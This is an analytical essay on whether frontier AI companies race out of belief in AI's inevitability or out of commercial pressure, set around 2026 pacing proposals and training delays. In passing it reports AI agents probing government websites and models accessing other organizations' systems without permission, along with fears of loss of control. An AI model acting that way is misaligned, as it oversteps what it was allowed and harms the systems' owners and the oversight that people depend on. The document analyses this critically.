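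The reviewers' comments are more informative than the ranking. Anthropic earned the best overall grade, yet several reviewers described it and OpenAI as racing toward recursive self-improvement at the risk of an irreversible loss of control. A company can test its models more thoroughly than its rivals and still create more danger because its models are more powerful. If a sense of mission leads people to work harder on both safety and capability, safety grades will reflect the extra safety work but not the danger added by more capable models.

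The reviewers also found that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' conduct. They contrasted what Demis Hassabis says about risk with Google's unhelpful attitude to regulation. They also criticized OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53 and for its connection to a political fund. This fits the view that money drives companies' conduct whatever their leaders believe. The contrast at Google could also mean that Hassabis is sincere but does not control the company's lobbyists.

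### What insiders have said

Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. He resigned days after the GPT-4o launch, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but sources told Fortune that it never delivered it (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). William Saunders, an engineer who had left that February, also described rushed safety work "in service of meeting the shipping date".

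Both men blamed products and deadlines, which supports the explanation that money and competition weakened safety practice. Leike soon joined Anthropic, which suggests that he objected to OpenAI's priorities more than to building advanced AI.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is more relevant to belief. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic was racing to get there first because it thought it was the only responsible laboratory. If he is right, the destiny claim is making Anthropic race, and the company's confidence in its own care is part of the danger. Coxon is a better witness than most because he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. However, he was a researcher, not one of the executives who set the schedule, and in this remark he did not identify a test that Anthropic skipped or a release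 it hurried for this reason.

Coxon also insisted that the fear inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that executives choose sensible words for the press but express fear in private, the opposite of how salesmen would behave. VandeHei and Allen had spoken to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them increasingly worried. This is decent evidence that the fear is sincere, though it doesn't show whether the same people sincerely believe that AI is inevitable.

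Evan Hubinger, who agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic, added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. If so, the people with the most power to slow the company down tend to be the most concerned, yet it has kept developing more powerful models. The belief that others would carry on regardless would explain this, but so would the money at stake, and neither Hubinger nor Marks said which mattered more.

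David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, and he described the company's culture as "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson's job gave him a close view of the gap between what the company did and what it published, but a complaint about culture could be about deadlines, secrecy or belief, and his does not help show which.

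On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, advised people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. This advice contradicts the argument that employees may as well stay because someone else would take their jobs. The risk is that those who remain will be the least worried about danger. A company could then become more reckless without anyone in it changing their mind, and a researcher who followed it over time might wrongly conclude that its leaders' beliefs had changed.

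Resignations are a biased sample of employees' views. Contented employees have little reason to speak publicly, and unhappy ones may not be free to. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release staff from confidentiality agreements so they could warn the public. The Index's reviewers criticized Meta for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from disparaging it. The lack of similar warnings from Meta's staff is therefore weak evidence that they are satisfied.

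### Releases that companies delayed or restricted

Companies that talk most about historic stakes have sometimes held back products. In April 2026, Anthropic described a model, Mythos, that had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in almost every major operating system and browser. It could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public only in June. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds. The government later placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model.

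By restricting Mythos, Anthropic gave up the many customers that the model's abilities would have attracted. The later suspension was not voluntary, so it is not evidence about whether Anthropic is willing to hold back.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6 Astra because hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It began releasing the model on 3 September, although it had rated Astra's cybersecurity risk "critical", a rating it had never given a model before (Fortune, 2026). Under OpenAI's framework, a critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. The delay shows that OpenAI would accept losing a few weeks because of a specific danger, but not that it would accept a much longer delay.

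After disclosing its own security breaches on 30 July, Anthropic stopped testing its AI on cybersecurity problems. This removed one way for an agent to escape and do damage. But it also meant the company would learn less about what its models could do, so the decision is not clearly a gain for safety.

The kind of danger best explains these choices. A model that can break into browsers could harm identifiable people within days, and its developer might face lawsuits and government orders. Companies have reason to be careful about that whether or not they think advanced AI is inevitable. The loss of control that Coxon and Hubinger fear is less certain and more distant, and there is still no agreement on what evidence should make a company stop. Before the training delays of September 2026, developers held back more readily over hacking than over superintelligence, even though many of them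 think superintelligence is the greater danger.

The companies' safety research is also evidence against a simple link between talk of destiny and neglect of safety. The Index's reviewers rated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above the other six companies on existential safety because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers. Reviewers still thought none of the three had an explicit strategy for controlling future systems, and one objected to relying on tools for looking inside models because "detection is not prevention".

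Some of the people doing this research joined because they believed the stakes were enormous, so here belief has probably increased caution. Money matters too, since rich companies can afford large research teams and customers prefer models that behave reliably. But a company can do safety research without giving up its place in the race, and the research can even become a reason to stay in front. Anthropic made that argument when it revised its policy in February, writing that responsible developers who paused alone "would lose their ability to do safety research".

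## What happened when AI leaders called for a slower pace

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that if careful companies paused alone, careless ones would set the pace. In the months that followed, its chief executive and several of his competitors began saying that the industry should slow down. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no rival had agreed to wait.

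These months are the closest thing to a test of whether inevitability talk affects conduct. If developers hurry because they believe nobody can change the pace, they should become more careful once they stop believing it, but if commercial pressure drives them whatever they believe, their conduct should change little.

### From the employees' statement to the November essays

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They warned that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. They wanted the world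 to have this option, but did not ask anyone to start pacing.

Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI signed the statement. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in a personal comment, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that the statement would establish "common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Common knowledge would help if the companies are in a coordination game, where each is more willing to be cautious when it expects the others to be.

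Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that people learned more about the Hugging Face incident over the summer, and many became far more alarmed. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety.

On 12 September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. Eight months earlier he had described even a substantial slowdown as untenable. Now Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

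1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
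3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He thought an agreement with China would be easiest on obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, harder on testing models before release, and hardest on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his argument that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

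Within 24 hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's call to slow down. Connor Martin found their agreement remarkable in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Later that month he asked the UN Security Council for shared international standards.

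The US government's response was much more modest. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees them all. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, and none of its layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

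On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay outlining a possible law. He wanted risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also wanted to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

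Altman and Greg Brockman replied within hours with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which they called their "closest approximation of model IQ".

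Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until somebody settles these questions, the proposal restricts nobody, including OpenAI.

### What the companies changed

Four changes went beyond statements:

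- OpenAI stopped training its latest models in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that this was its second halt in three months. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.
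- Both companies let in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October, announced that six METR staff had received employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, under which OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.
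- Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the new model from theft and to improve its alignment.
- Anthropic adopted an experimental 14-day wait. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, explains that it applies after the company trains any model that "advances the frontier", before staff use that model in research to make future models more capable.

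OpenAI's two halts both followed incidents, so they show only that the company reacts to visible failures. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of a change in attitude, because Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. Outsiders cannot check this claim, and Anthropic had already disclosed four cases in which its models accessed other organizations' systems without permission. But none of those cases had forced it to wait in November.

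StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that the delay is "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But in September Amodei said that "an extra year or two" for safety work before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is only about 12% of one year. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post replied to skeptics that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

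The 14-day wait does little at today's speeds, but it could matter later. If a company trains a new frontier model every 120 days and uses each one to help build the next, the wait lengthens that cycle by at most 12%, and by less if researchers keep working with the older model in the meantime. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would lengthen it by almost half. Even if all other work took no time, the company could produce only 26 generations in a year. The wait would therefore slow Anthropic most when recursive self-improvement was close, which is also when the company would be most tempted to abandon a rule that nobody else enforces.

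OpenAI stopped training in September and Anthropic postponed it in November, neither with any guarantee that rivals would do the same. Gao had written in July that nobody was willing to stop alone, but both companies did so for short periods. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's pause came "at a real competitive cost", and the company survived it. Companies could evidently delay training for weeks despite competition, though nobody has tried delaying it for a year.

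### What carried on

The same companies kept selling AI, raising money and announcing new abilities. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra nine days before Amodei's September essay. On the day of the White House accord, it introduced a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, adds that *The New York Times* published an investigation during Altman's speech. The newspaper reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' systems.

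None of these launches broke a promise. Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting model training or technical progress, and a company that stops training its next model can still sell the ones it has. But product launches bring in customers who expect better models, which makes the next delay more expensive. Progress also still looked fast from outside. Before the 30 November essays appeared, AI had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

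Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. A leaked version of its prospectus had described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning to investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic announced its training delay eleven days after trading began, when it could no longer jeopardize the offering. That timing invites suspicion, but it also meant that the company risked disappointing its new shareholders.

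Altman postponed OpenAI's public offering, saying it should wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions". At about the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The postponement may have spared OpenAI some pressure from the stock market, but it did not leave the company short of money for computing power.

Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. Companies that buy chips during a slowdown can train faster when it ends, so a delay in training can be shorter than it looks. AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's September essay, so investors seem to have taken the calls for restraint seriously, at least for a few days. Their reaction showed executives what a longer slowdown might cost.

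### What the leaders still call impossible

In his second essay, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first depends on what others would do, so the other two would be reasons not to want a pause even if everyone agreed to one.

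He was much less fatalistic about risk. He recalled people who imagined AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster, and replied that the risk depends heavily on the choices of developers and societies. So he now treats the speed and safety of AI as open to choice, but he still treats it as inevitable that somebody will build it.

Altman and Brockman changed their language more. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders had called superintelligence an inherent part of the technological path. In November 2026, they wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. This is a promise about OpenAI's own conduct, which someone could make while still being certain that another company would go ahead. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

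Martin thinks there is a "collective fatalism in the industry", a belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. He says that anyone who accepts this will find an indefinite pause impractical and hope instead that pacing adds "just enough drag" for safety to catch up. Martin is an outside observer who used to review foreign investments for the US Treasury, and this is his own impression, though it fits what Amodei wrote. His reasoning applies only to an indefinite pause, not to one of several years.

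He also says the companies are in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where neither will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. If assurance would be enough to make them slow down, though, their situation is closer to a coordination game.

The leaders' actions matched what they said was possible. They slowed down a little after they stopped calling a slowdown impossible, but they still called a pause impossible, and nobody paused for long. We should expect this if beliefs limit the options leaders consider, but also if money sets the limits, because a company can absorb a six-week delay much more easily than a two-year one.

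The White House changed its position least. Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI, but told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes", and that it was "leading China by a lot" and would keep the lead. Two weeks earlier, his Treasury secretary had argued that America could not pause because China would not. A large lead ought to make a short delay safer, yet both men rejected slowing down. This suggests that the administration's position does not depend much on how close China is. Trump may simply want the lead for its own sake, in which case he would not give up any of it, whatever he learned about China.

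### Objections to pacing

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, saw little left to do after the accord. He wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Companies can change their own controls much faster than Congress can pass a law, which supports his view. But Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start", and its text leaves room for later laws. The report about OpenAI's ignored warnings also shows the weakness of relying on internal controls, since a company can overrule the people whose job is to notice danger.

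Dave Karpf objects from the other side in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), where he writes, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He argues that technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation can change what makes money. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". He also thinks Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, since they would require rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already has.

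Karpf was right about the public offering, which went ahead two months later. His claim about self-interest is harder to assess. A rule that copies Anthropic's practices would burden its competitors more than Anthropic, but the same is true of any good practice that one company adopts first. Some of Amodei's later positions are difficult to explain as commercial strategy. In his November essay, he opposed weakening companies' legal liability for harm and said states should be free to pass stricter rules than the federal government in most areas. He also delayed his company's model before any law required it.

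Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is more convincing. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires them. Karpf asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn far less than the company's engineers, he expects many of them to apply for jobs at the company they are evaluating. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to act as a check on its client Enron, which collapsed in scandal in 2001.

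Amodei partly agrees. He wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and he proposes testing by government agencies or organizations they license. METR's right to publish without a veto also gives it more independence than an ordinary contractor. But a license would not solve the problem of pay, and until a law passes, Anthropic can end the arrangement.

Others mocked AI executives for asking for limits on AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically wished that someone could do something about it. The joke is fair in that Altman can slow OpenAI whenever he likes, as he did in September. But he cannot slow Google or xAI, so a leader who wants the whole field to go slower has reason both to act alone and to ask for rules.

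Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts the strategy behind it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to better safety, and that it draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a poor exchange because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He also notes that Amodei admits a company can influence others from second place.

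Anthropic did give up some speed with the November delay, and Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage. He agrees with Amodei on liability and on letting states regulate. He also agrees that America has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. But a six-week delay doesn't answer his main objection. Anthropic postponed a more powerful model to train it more safely, and it still intends to train it.

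In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and policy plans, suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation instead of the international effort the employees had asked for. An American law could bind all the leading American companies without Beijing's agreement. It would also remove much of the excuse that rivals will go ahead, since most of the rivals that OpenAI and Anthropic worry about from month to month are also American.

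### Why the test is imperfect

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that more capable systems with similar faults could do catastrophic damage within a year. He did not say that he had changed his mind about inevitability, and this new evidence of danger might have led a cautious executive to slow down, even one who had never thought AI inevitable.

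He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so companies would not have known what to do with the extra time. He was arguing that slowing down would have been useless, not impossible. If this was his main objection, better models were enough to remove it, and his beliefs about rivals mattered less than his January essay suggests.

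The order of events differs between the two companies. OpenAI first halted development in July, before its leaders endorsed a slowdown, and it halted again after another set of incidents. The incidents probably changed both what OpenAI's leaders said and what the company did. At Anthropic, the public statements came first. Amodei's signature came in July, his essay in September and the delay in November. The hypothesis predicts this order, but an executive who had decided to slow down for some other reason might also have prepared the public first.

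Political and public pressure grew over the same months. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew wide attention to the risk of extinction, and lawmakers pressed the companies to slow down. By late November, Lotz was reporting that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were building. A company that expects regulation has an incentive to show it can restrain itself and to propose rules it could accept.

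The leaders of Google and xAI also endorsed a slower pace in September, but neither company seems to have announced a training delay like Anthropic's or OpenAI's. If neither did, a change in what leaders say is not enough on its own to change what their companies do. Google and xAI may have had less reason to act, since the most alarming incident happened at OpenAI, or their leaders may have meant their endorsements less seriously.

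Anthropic's decision in January will be more informative than its announcement in November. Amodei has said that the company needs a higher standard of alignment and security before it trains the next model. If the company has not met that standard by January, a rival has just released a stronger model, and no new incident has forced a decision, its leaders will have to choose between delaying again and lowering the standard.
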